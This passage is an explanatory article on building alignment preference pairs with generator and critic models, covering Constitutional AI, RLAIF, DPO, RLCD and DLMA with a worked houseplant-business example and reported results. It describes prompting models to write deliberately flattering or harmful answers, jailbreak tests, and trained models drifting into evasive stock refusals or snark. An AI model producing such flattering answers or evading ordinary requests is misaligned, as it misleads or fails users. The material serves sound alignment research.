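# Generating preference pairs of bad and aligned answers with a generator and a separate critic model

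## How a generator and a critic make a preference pair

A preference pair is a training example for a language model, made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. The better answer is called the chosen answer, and the worse one is the rejected answer. Late in a model's development, once it can follow instructions, developers train it on thousands of these pairs to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely.

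People originally supplied all the preference labels, but developers can also have models make the whole pair. In one method, a model called the generator writes a bad answer that deliberately breaks a written principle and an aligned answer that is meant to follow it. A separate model, the critic, scores the aligned answer against the principle and gives written feedback, and the generator revises the answer until its score reaches a set threshold. Developers then use the finished pair to help train a target model, which may be the generator or another model. The best-known precedent for this feedback and revision is Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles called a constitution.

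### Why developers replaced human labels

Preference pairs became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model produces two answers to a prompt, and a human annotator picks the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single quality score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

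Human annotation is the expensive part of making preference pairs. In *Lecture 7* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while the same judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Models also label data much faster, which shortens every experiment that depends on the labels. He adds that replacing human annotators with models became practical only with models about as capable as GPT-4, because earlier ones were too unreliable to write or supervise training data.

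When a model picks the better answer, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In an early test at Google, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had the large version of the language model PaLM 2 choose between existing answers. They trained a reward model on those choices and used it to train the smallest PaLM 2, then did the same with human choices. Human evaluators preferred the two resulting models to a baseline without this training at nearly the same rate: 71 percent of the time for AI labels and 73 percent for human labels on summaries, and 63 and 64 percent on helpful dialogue. On a set of prompts about harm, they rated 88 percent of answers harmless after AI labels, 76 percent after human labels and 64 percent for the baseline. The labelling model only judged answers and did not write or revise any, so the result supports only the judging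 part of the generator-critic loop, on three tasks and with models that are now old. According to Lambert, later studies with broader tests got the best mix by sending hard cases to people and most of the rest to models.

Labels from a critic model are cheaper than human labels but have a different kind of error. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does, so any bias in the model's preferences carries into training. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias. A tired annotator's mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels, but a critic biased towards long answers favours them in every pair. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories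 still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, and this difference may be one reason.

### The loss that turns pairs into training

Pairs can feed a reward model, as in RLHF, but developers can also skip that stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model on the pairs themselves. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the shift of an answer, $s(y)$, which is how far training has moved the logarithm of that answer's probability:

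$$s(y)=\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss, meaning the number that training tries to make small, compares the shifts of the two answers in each pair:

$$\text{loss}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w)-s(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (w for the winner, l for the loser).
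- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the target model, the numbers that training changes. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those weights gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the target model from before this training.
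- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the target model may move from the reference.
- $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The loss falls when training raises the target model's log-probability for the chosen answer by more than its log-probability for the rejected answer. Before training, the two models are identical, so both shifts are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. With $\beta=0.1$, the input to $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$, and the loss falls to about 0.47. If the chosen answer's log-probability had instead fallen by 2 and the rejected answer's had risen by 3, the loss would have risen to about 0.97.

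The size of each correction depends on how badly the model currently ranks the pair. In the calculation above, the correctly ranked pair gets a weight of 0.38 and the wrongly ranked pair gets 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The formula comes from RLHF by a change of variables. RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for straying from the reference. The best possible model under that rule gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

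$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute in practice. It depends on the prompt alone, though, and both answers in a pair share a prompt. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that one answer beats another at $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. In that difference $Z(x)$ cancels, and the DPO loss remains. The language model's own probabilities do the work of the reward model.

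The critic's score only determines whether a pair enters the data. The loss includes neither the score nor the principle, so a chosen answer that scored 9 counts the same as one that scored 8. The target model has to learn the principle from the differences between the two answers, which can include length or tone.

Length is the easiest of these to see. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so a longer answer can change the loss more, regardless of its quality. In *Thomson*, a report on models that Thomson Reuters built from open ones, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) therefore divide each sum by the number of tokens. They also add a second term that rewards the model for reproducing the chosen answer, because without it the loss can improve even as both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability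 falls faster. Rafailov and colleagues tested their method on models of up to 6 billion parameters, while the larger of the two models that Chen and colleagues started from has 397 billion.

### The loop, step by step

The example in these steps is invented, including the answers, the feedback and the scores.

1. The developer selects a prompt and a principle that bears on it. The principle here is "do not flatter the user at the cost of accuracy". The user plans to resign next month and sell houseplants by subscription at $25 a box. The plant, pot and postage cost $27 a box, but the user expects to make up the difference with volume, and asks for an opinion.

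2. The generator receives the prompt, the principle and an instruction to break the principle in a believable way. It writes the bad answer: "This is a fantastic plan. People love plants, subscriptions bring steady income, and your energy will carry you through the early months. Once the subscribers arrive, the profits will follow. Hand in your notice with confidence."

3. The generator receives the same prompt again, now with an instruction to follow the principle. Its first aligned answer reads: "You have spotted a real market and built a great foundation. Do keep an eye on costs as you grow, since margins in this business can be thin, and think about how to stand out from competitors. Good luck!"

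4. The critic receives the prompt, the principle and this answer. It gives a score of 5 out of 10 and explains: "The answer warns of thin margins, but the margin is negative. Each box loses $2, and growth makes the loss larger. Put this first, with the figures. Cut 'great foundation', which the figures contradict. Say what would have to change before the user resigns."

5. The generator receives its own answer together with the feedback and writes a revision: "At these prices the plan loses money. Each box brings in $25 and costs you $27, so 500 subscribers would lose you $1,000 a month, and more subscribers would lose you more. Before you resign, find out whether customers would pay $35, or whether you can get the cost of a box down to about $18. If neither works, I would not leave a job for this."

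6. The critic scores the revision 9, remarking only that it leaves out advertising. The developer has set the threshold at 8, so revision stops. After a score of 7 the loop would have gone back to step 5 with new feedback, up to a cap of, say, three rounds.

7. The program stores the user's prompt with the revision as the chosen answer and the flattering reply as the rejected one. The scores, the feedback and the half-hearted first attempt stay out of the pair. So does the principle, if the developer wants the target model to behave this way without a reminder.

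After step 2, the critic can also check that the bad answer breaks the principle. Many generators are trained not to give bad advice, so one might add a sentence such as "though do check your unit costs", which would blur the contrast the pair is meant to teach. The developer can use the pair if the critic gives the flattering answer a 2, but if it gives a 6, either the generator has to write a worse answer or the developer drops the prompt.

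### How working systems fill in the parts

A bad answer can be too obviously bad to teach much. To avoid this, *LiteSearch-VL* (2026), which trains small models to search with text and images, sets strict rules for GPT-5, which writes the rejected steps. The text must sound as though the writer believes it, with no hint that the mistake is deliberate. It must show the particular failure that the developers requested, such as a weak search query, and must not contain the correct final answer. The mistake must also be one that a real small model would make, not a strawman. In the invented example, "quit today, you will be a billionaire" would break the rule against strawmen.

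Another way to get believable failures is to collect them from the model under training. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026), that model answers prompts with several checkable requirements, and the method focuses on answers that meet at least half of them but not all. A stronger teacher model diagnoses the failure and gives hints, and the model under training corrects its answer. The teacher also tries to write a new prompt that the failed answer would satisfy, so the same answer can yield two pairs, rejected in the first and chosen in the second. Both systems deal with search or checkable instructions, and neither shows how to use such failures for a principle about values, where no program can count the requirements met.

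A critic can give more structured output than a number and a paragraph. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses templates that prompt the critic for a rationale and a short list of required changes, then instruct the reviser to use only that critique, which leaves less room for unrelated edits. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a separate critic, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, alongside the writer. Its 1-to-10 rubric covers the quality of the critique, how much of it the revision used, and whether the answer improved.

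A critic can print its score directly. In one of their experiments, Lee and colleagues instead took the probability that the model gave to each score from 1 to 10 and calculated the weighted average. For example, a critic that put 10 percent on a 4, 60 percent on a 5 and 30 percent on a 6 would return 5.2. This method can separate answers that would all have received a printed 5.

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a close precedent for the stopping rule. A single model answers with the constitution in its context, rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and writes a critique and a revision if any rating falls below 3, even if the average is high. The cycle can repeat until every principle passes or a set number of rounds is reached, though the experiments used only one round. The threshold also spares good answers from needless revision, which can make them worse.

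Every round takes computation. With GPT-4.1-Mini and a constitution of twelve demanding principles, a plain answer took 742 tokens on average and broke a principle in 7.7 percent of the ratings. The full procedure took 3,717 tokens and lowered violations to 3.5 percent. Bell and colleagues also adapted an older method that revises more freely. One cycle of that method used 7,277 tokens and had a violation rate of 1.8 percent. Running it to its end used nearly three times as many, 20,744, and lowered the rate only to 1.4 percent.

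Bell and colleagues then used DPO to train GPT-4.1-Mini on 1,364 pairs from this procedure, each with the model's first answer as rejected and its revision as chosen. The results suggest that revised answers do not automatically make good pairs. The model's average score without the constitution in the prompt rose only from 1.68 to 1.70 out of 5, whereas training it to imitate 1,664 revised answers raised the score to 4.60. The comparison is uneven because the imitation run used a learning-rate multiplier twenty times as large and one more pass through the data. But the pairs may also have been part of the problem. The model had written the rejected answers with the constitution in its prompt, so they were often fairly good already, and the pairs showed little of the ordinary behaviour that the training should have removed. Deliberately bad rejected answers would widen the difference in quality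 within each pair, though Bell and colleagues did not try them.

Among large systems, the stage that Chen and colleagues call Constitutional DPO comes closest to the whole loop. The original model's answer to a sensitive political or historical question becomes the rejected answer. Three other open models rewrite it with a constitution in their prompt, and a judge model removes rewrites that are outdated or vague or that refuse to answer. The remaining rewrites become the chosen answers. The rejected answer is the one the model gives naturally, so nobody has to ask for a bad one, and the judge filters without giving feedback. For reasoning tasks, the same team uses a critic that gives the writing model one hint per round until the critic signals that the reasoning is sufficient or the allotted rounds run out.

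After the full process, both starting models gained about 75 points on a 100-point measure of alignment on contested geopolitical topics, while their general ability changed by no more than a point. The process also included a direct edit to the models' weights and pairs that human experts wrote or corrected, so the gain cannot be credited to the machine-made pairs alone.

### What the builder has to decide

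*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build such data, divides the work into producing candidate answers, evaluating them and turning the judgements into a training signal. Developers who use a generator and a critic have five decisions to make.

- Who writes. One generator can write both answers, or the target model can supply the rejected answer and a stronger model the chosen one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, also list pools of many models and answers that people selected.
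- Who judges. The critic can be the generator itself, a larger relative, a model from another developer or a panel. For one of their data sets, Chen and colleagues kept every model from the judge's family out of the pool that wrote the answers.
- What the critic returns: a pass or fail, one score, a score for each principle, a list of required changes, or some mixture of these.
- Where the threshold lies, and how many rounds the generator gets to reach it.
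- What to discard. Candidates include aligned answers that never pass, bad answers that turn out to comply, and prompts that produce either too often. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), stricter agreement among several evaluators improved the trained model, until the filter left too few examples to learn from.

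## Constitutional AI: one model criticises and revises its own answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used one model as both generator and critic to make Anthropic's assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. Their only human input on harm was 16 written principles and a small number of worked examples, though they still used human labels for helpfulness. The model first learns to imitate revised answers, then learns from another model's comparisons of answers.

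### Revising harmful answers

The starting model had learned from human feedback to be helpful, but nobody had trained it to refuse. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replies that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. After a second instruction to remove the harmful content, the model writes a new answer that advises against the idea.

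The program then deletes the critique and puts the revision directly after the user's prompt. The result has the same form as the original exchange, so the procedure can run again with another randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues ran it four times on each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of these to provoke harmful answers, and a model had generated the rest. The model sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a revision, or the reverse, so its input also included examples of both.

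The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. They started with a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers to preserve its usefulness. They used the harmful first answers only to produce the revisions and never trained the model on them as rejected answers.

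Those first answers were bad because the model had no safety training, not because anyone told it to break a rule. This approach therefore needs a model without safety training and prompts that invite harm. A safety-trained model would refuse many of those prompts, leaving little to revise. The approach also gives the developer little control over which principle an answer breaks. Instructing a generator to break a particular principle avoids both limits, if the generator complies.

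### Comparing answers with a feedback model

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each harmful prompt twice. A feedback model then read both answers and one of the principles, and chose the less harmful answer in a multiple-choice question. The feedback model was usually a pretrained model that had not gone through the revision stage, so even the original method used a separate judge here, though one from the same developer. Neither answer was deliberately bad, because both came from a model that had already learned from revisions.

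Bai and colleagues used the feedback model's probabilities as labels. If the model gave answer A a 70 percent chance of being better, the label was 0.7 instead of 1. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 100 percent, and the model trained on them gave more extreme answers. Restricting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent made the answers less extreme. The researchers combined the labels with human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning.

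Crowdworkers then compared the resulting models in conversation. After the first stage, the model was less harmful than the helpful-only one but more harmful than one Anthropic had trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harm. After the second stage, it was less harmful than both. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, which put the human-label model at a disadvantage because its training data had probably rewarded evasion. Too much training in the second stage made the model harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

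### What repeated revision and written critiques add

Bai and colleagues tested repeated revision by scoring the answers with reward models trained on human labels. The harmlessness score rose with each revision, while the score for helpfulness alone fell. They also inspected the answers and found that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. They warn that these reward models are less reliable at high scores, so a rising score does not prove that the answers are improving.

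One example in the paper shows how revising without a stopping rule can make an answer worse. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first answer gives tips. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. In the second critique the model writes that this answer is perfect, but the procedure still requires another revision. In the fourth critique it writes that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nothing in the prompt suggests a child. The final revision no longer mentions that theft is illegal.

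The researchers also tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the critique made almost no difference. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size they used, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions still improved on the original answers. A model that size probably needed only the instruction to remove harmful content. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

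This result may not extend to principles that need more specific feedback. A model can remove burglary advice without a detailed critique, but it would not learn from a general instruction to "remove flattery" that a houseplant business loses $2 on every box. A longer list of principles also did not raise the harmlessness scores, though the researchers expected it to make the revisions more varied.

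On 438 questions that asked which of two answers was more helpful, honest or harmless, accuracy rose with model size, and written reasoning improved the larger models' accuracy further. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. These results are for models from 2022, so the error rate of their critiques is weak evidence about a current model's. Anthropic still builds on the approach. In January 2026 it said that its Claude models use a newer constitution to write training data, including rankings of possible answers and answers in line with the constitution's values.

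### Turning revisions into DPO pairs

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, reproduced the method in *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024). Its team made preference pairs using the harmful answers that the original method had left unused. They chose Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model with few guardrails. The model answered Anthropic's published prompts, criticised its answers against Anthropic's principles and revised them. The team had to add worked examples, partly because some revisions opened with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", which a target model could learn to copy. Some critiques also missed clear violations.

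The team split about 42,600 examples in half. One half supplied revised answers for supervised fine-tuning. The other supplied preference pairs for DPO, with each original answer as the rejected answer and its revision as the chosen one. Training started from the pretrained version of the same Mistral model, and the fine-tuning data also included general conversations to keep the model helpful.

The team tested safety by giving each model ten harmful prompts, with and without an instruction to behave safely, and with and without a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They also trained a version with humorous, sarcastic refusals. The table shows how many of the ten answers avoided harmful content.

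| Model | Plain prompt | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Jailbreak and safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Humorous version, SFT only | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Humorous version, SFT and DPO | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Training on revised answers clearly helped, but for the standard version, the preference pairs made no detectable difference in this test. This fits Bell and colleagues' result with GPT-4.1-Mini. The pairs did seem to help the humorous version resist the jailbreak, but Hugging Face recommended the version without DPO because the one with DPO had become too snarky. A test with ten prompts can detect only large effects, and the team called this part of its evaluation "vibes based".

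The target model remained helpful after training. Including a modest share of revised answers in the fine-tuning data raised its score from about 6.25 to 6.38 on MT-Bench, a test in which a GPT-4 judge grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The team suspected that the target model had simply learned some skill from the chat model that wrote the revisions. Scores varied more after DPO but showed no sign of a significant drop.

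The training record in Hugging Face's model card, *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, suggests problems with the DPO stage. The final model ranked 67 percent of held-out pairs correctly, against 50 percent for guessing. Between the hundredth step and the end of training, the average log-probability fell from −184 to −330 for rejected answers and from −196 to −295 for chosen ones. The gap widened as intended, but both kinds of answer became less likely, which is the problem that the extra term in Chen and colleagues' loss addresses. The loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point, 0.50, soon after the first of three passes through the data, then rose to 0.63, so the later passes probably taught the model to memorise its training pairs. The data also included a general preference set, so the revision pairs may not be the cause of these problems.

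### Collapse in a small model

A similar procedure went wrong with Llama 3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, taught the model to follow instructions and then had it answer harmful prompts, criticise its answers and revise them. After supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 revisions, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, chose the less harmful one. Zhang then trained the model with DPO on 5,000 of these pairs.

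On a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 71 to 42 percent. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because of the second turn of the conversations, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28. The model also began repeating the same polite closing lines at the end of some answers. Zhang calls this model collapse, a term for the decline of models trained on model-generated text.

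Zhang traced the fault to the first stage. Many of the model's own revisions contained strings of repeated emojis, and the fine-tuned model appears to have learned the repetition and extended it to whole sentences. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang based it on inspecting the data and did not train a second model on clean revisions to see whether the repetition disappeared.

Zhang concludes that self-improvement may appear only in larger models, but a test of one model is weak evidence for that. Hugging Face reported no such collapse with a model of 7 billion parameters. It started from a stronger chat model, showed it worked examples and mixed the revisions with general conversations. Any of these differences could have mattered as much as size.

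The experiment shows a limit of separate judges. GPT-4o was much stronger than the generator, but it received only finished pairs and instructions about harm, so it had to choose one answer even if both ended in a string of emojis. A critic that can send an answer back for revision could remove such a defect, as long as its instructions cover the answer's form as well as the principle.

### Repairing the data with an outside model

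Zhang suggested that a stronger model should clean the revisions before training, and later tried this in a Stanford course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. The cleaner was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. It removed repeated sentences, emojis, stray foreign characters and sentences that broke off in the middle. It was not allowed to add content, change the meaning or change how firm a refusal was, since such changes could have altered which answer in a pair was better.

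GPT-4o-mini first cleaned the revisions for supervised fine-tuning, then cleaned both answers in each new pair before GPT-4o judged them. The second pass was included because a model can still repeat itself somewhat after training on clean text. The two passes covered about 22,000 answers in all.

During DPO, the share of pairs the model ranked correctly rose from 32 to 68 percent. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell slightly, from 1.20 to 1.14. Zhang takes these figures as evidence that the model did not collapse. But ranking accuracy measures how the model ranks existing answers, whereas collapse appears in the text it generates. The fall in entropy is only indirect evidence of whether collapse occurred.

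The project included code to measure repetition, helpfulness and successful attacks, but Zhang had not yet run these tests on the new models. Zhang also did no matching run on uncleaned data, and the new run used almost twice as many pairs as the old one. A solo course report with these gaps is weak evidence. It shows that an outside model can clean the data at this scale and that training then runs smoothly, but not that cleaning prevents collapse or preserves the gain in safety.

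### What self-criticism leaves to a separate critic

Self-criticism can remove blatant harm, and in Hugging Face's small test this was enough to train a safer model. But it depends on the generator recognising its own mistake. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first edited the models to suppress refusals, then had each one answer 90 harmful prompts and criticise and revise its answers.

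The two models built on Llama improved most. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to detect the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but then added a warning and kept the harmful content, so a critic also has to check whether the revision fixed what the critique found.

The failures may partly come from the editing, which reduced Qwen-2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement from 74 to 54 percent, close to chance. The edited model still did fairly well on multiple-choice safety questions, so a model may recognise harm among fixed options but miss it when writing a critique. A good multiple-choice score is therefore not enough for a developer to choose a critic, because the loop also depends on useful written feedback.

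Self-criticism is also unreliable in reasoning tasks. In *RealCritic* (2025), models criticised and corrected their own solutions, and the average change from their direct solutions ranged from a loss of 5.1 percent to a gain of 3.3 percent. The best result came from o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which gained 24 percent on college mathematics but did worse after self-criticism on specialised science questions. These models are now old, but their mixed results are a reason to check whether self-criticism helps on a given task before using it.

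The clearest move from self-criticism to a separate critic is in *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions Technical Report* (Lambert, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open data set. The team steered open models, including one with 70 billion parameters, into conversations that would break a chosen principle. The models could not reliably criticise their own conversations, so GPT-4 wrote the critiques and the open models wrote the revisions. This produced about 61,000 pairs, with the original answer as rejected and the revision as chosen, but the team did not train a model on them. They expected that newer open models might manage without GPT-4.

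Only 25 to 35 percent of the conversations broke a principle, even though the models had been steered towards doing so. GPT-4 therefore had to confirm each violation before explaining it.

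## RLCD: prompting a model to write the bad answer on purpose

Constitutional AI leaves the flaws in its bad answers largely to chance. A developer can instead ask a model for a bad answer. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a training method called reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. A model answers the same conversation twice, once under a prompt that asks for a quality such as harmlessness and once under a prompt that asks for the opposite. The first answer becomes the chosen one and the second the rejected one, regardless of what they contain.

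### Two prompts that differ in a few words

RLCD addresses a weakness of RLAIF, which is that two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so the judge's choice between them is mostly noise. In one example, a user who wants to ruin someone's reputation plans to spread an insulting claim. LLaMA-7B, a pretrained Meta model with 7 billion parameters, goes along with the plan in both of its ordinary answers. When the same model judged the two answers, it gave one a 58 percent chance of being better. With RLCD's opposed prompts, the model calls the claim a bad idea with serious consequences in one answer and begins the other with "By all means, please do".

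Yang and colleagues used short prompts. Because LLaMA-7B continues a transcript, they added a description in parentheses, such as "ethical response" or "toxic response", to the label that introduces the assistant's next turn. They put the opposite description on the assistant's earlier turns to sharpen the contrast. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs of descriptions to match the 16 principles of Constitutional AI and drew one pair at random for each conversation.

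They give two rules for writing the prompts:

- The good prompt must be more likely than the bad one to produce the desired quality. The label depends entirely on this, because nothing checks the answers afterwards.
- In every other respect, the two prompts should look as similar as possible. Any other difference between them can become a difference between the answers, which the target model may also learn. For example, if the good prompt were a paragraph long and the bad one only three words, the good answers might be longer too, and training would reward length.

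Yang and colleagues recommend paying more attention to the second rule, because the method amplified even small hints. When the prompts mentioned politeness, the target model quickly learned to open most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many of those mentions. In a separate run where the descriptions mentioned only harm, the model often gave answers unrelated to the conversation, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything harmful. A critic that scores answers only for harm would accept both habits.

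### Results against ordinary AI feedback

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: harmless answers, helpful answers and story outlines. Each task had about 40,000 conversations or story premises. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B wrote the pairs, and the target model was always LLaMA-7B. The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs, then used it to train the target model with reinforcement learning. As a baseline, they trained models with RLAIF, using the same model to write and judge the answers. For each comparison of two methods, people rated 200 pairs of answers on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 picked the better answer in 1,000 pairs.

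On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the RLCD model to the RLAIF model in 84.8 percent of comparisons when LLaMA-7B generated the preference data, but in only 60.3 percent when LLaMA-30B did. RLCD's lead in human ratings also narrowed, from 5.62 versus 3.38 with LLaMA-7B data to 4.71 versus 4.29 with LLaMA-30B data, on a scale where the two models' averages add up to 9.

Part of the first gap comes from a weak baseline. On 2,000 harmlessness comparisons with human labels, the reward model trained on 7B RLAIF data agreed with people only 35.6 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked for the "less harmful" answer may react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one. RLCD's reward model did only slightly better than guessing, agreeing with people 52.4 percent of the time with 7B data and 55.9 percent with 30B data.

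RLAIF also improved when the 30B judge received worked examples. GPT-4 then preferred the RLAIF model to the RLCD model in 57.9 percent of comparisons on harmlessness, but in only 43.1 percent on helpfulness. The RLAIF model had collapsed into giving a stock reply. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it responded with an apology and a statement that it was not sure how to help.

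The closest test of whether the bad answers help is a comparison with context distillation, which trains the target model to imitate only the good answers. With data generated by a 7B model, GPT-4 judged the RLCD model less harmful in 69.7 percent of cases, but human raters scored the two almost equally, at 4.51 to 4.49. On the helpfulness task, they clearly preferred RLCD, by 5.73 to 3.27. RLCD also uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation, so the bad answers may not explain the whole gain.

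### Whether a critic should overrule the label

In RLCD, the prompts determine the label, so a developer who adds a critic has to decide what to do when the critic prefers the answer meant to be bad. Yang and colleagues tested always following the critic's preference, with the model that wrote the answers acting as the critic. They kept the pairs from the opposed prompts but had this model relabel them with RLAIF's scoring prompts. They then trained a new target model on the relabelled pairs and had GPT-4 compare it with the original RLCD model.

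The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the original RLCD model, in percent. The comparisons with RLAIF are included for reference.

| Measure | Against relabelled pairs, 7B data | Against relabelled pairs, 30B data | Against RLAIF, 7B data | Against RLAIF, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0 | 54.6 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 75.8 | 53.2 | 71.0 | 55.3 |
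| Helpfulness | 86.3 | 47.3 | 85.4 | 47.8 |
| Story outlines | 88.8 | 36.4 | 78.5 | 35.9 |

Keeping the labels won easily on every measure with the 7B model, but with the 30B model it won only narrowly on harmlessness, by 54.6 to 45.4 percent, and lost on helpfulness and outlines. With 1,000 comparisons, chance can move an even split by about 3 points either way, so the loss on helpfulness may be noise, but the loss on outlines is too large for that. Yang and colleagues conclude that LLaMA-7B was better at writing contrasting answers than at labelling them, while the larger model was good enough to judge close cases.

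The result for outlines should be treated with some caution because no human raters took part in the relabelling test. In the comparison with RLAIF at 30B, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines 64.1 percent of the time, but human raters slightly preferred RLCD's, by 4.76 to 4.24. Human raters might also have disagreed with GPT-4 about the relabelled pairs.

RLCD's results against the model trained on relabelled pairs and against RLAIF are also similar, which suggests that those two models were about equally strong, even though the first had learned from answers written under opposed prompts. If so, most of RLCD's advantage came from its more accurate labels, and the wider contrast between answers added little once a weak judge had relabelled them. The evidence is indirect, because Yang and colleagues did not compare the two models with each other.

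A simple calculation shows when a critic's label should replace the one implied by the prompts. Suppose the prompts label the better answer as preferred in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and the critic's mistakes are unrelated to the prompts' mistakes. The table compares three policies for critics of different accuracy.

| Critic's accuracy | Keep every label | Let the critic relabel | Drop pairs where they disagree |
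|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 900 of 1,000 correct | 570 of 1,000 correct | 513 of 556 correct (92%) |
| 75% | 900 of 1,000 correct | 750 of 1,000 correct | 675 of 700 correct (96%) |
| 95% | 900 of 1,000 correct | 950 of 1,000 correct | 855 of 860 correct (99%) |

Relabelling helps only if the critic is more accurate than the prompts. Dropping the disputed pairs improves the labels even with a mediocre critic, but it shrinks the dataset, by almost half with the weakest critic. In practice, the benefit would probably be smaller than in the table. When two answers barely differ, the prompts and the critic are both more likely to get the pair wrong, so their mistakes will often coincide.

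### A score from the opposed prompts themselves

The 57 percent in the table is close to a measured value. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out that opposed prompts do not guarantee that the intended answer is better, because sampling is random and models can misread instructions. They had people label 1,000 pairs made with opposed prompts and asked several models which answer was better. Llama 2-7B agreed with the human labels 56.8 percent of the time, the 13B version 60.6 percent, the 70B version 66.2 percent and GPT-4 87.4 percent.

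Their method, DLMA, gets a better judgement from the small models without asking for one. It calculates how likely the generator was to write each answer under each of the two prompts:

$$R=\ln\frac{\pi(a_1\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_1\mid p_-,q)}-\ln\frac{\pi(a_2\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_2\mid p_-,q)}$$

Here $q$ is the user's question, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the good and bad prompts, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the answers written under them. $\pi$ is the probability the generator gives to an answer. Each fraction measures how much better an answer fits the good prompt than the bad one, and $R$ is the difference between the two answers on this measure.

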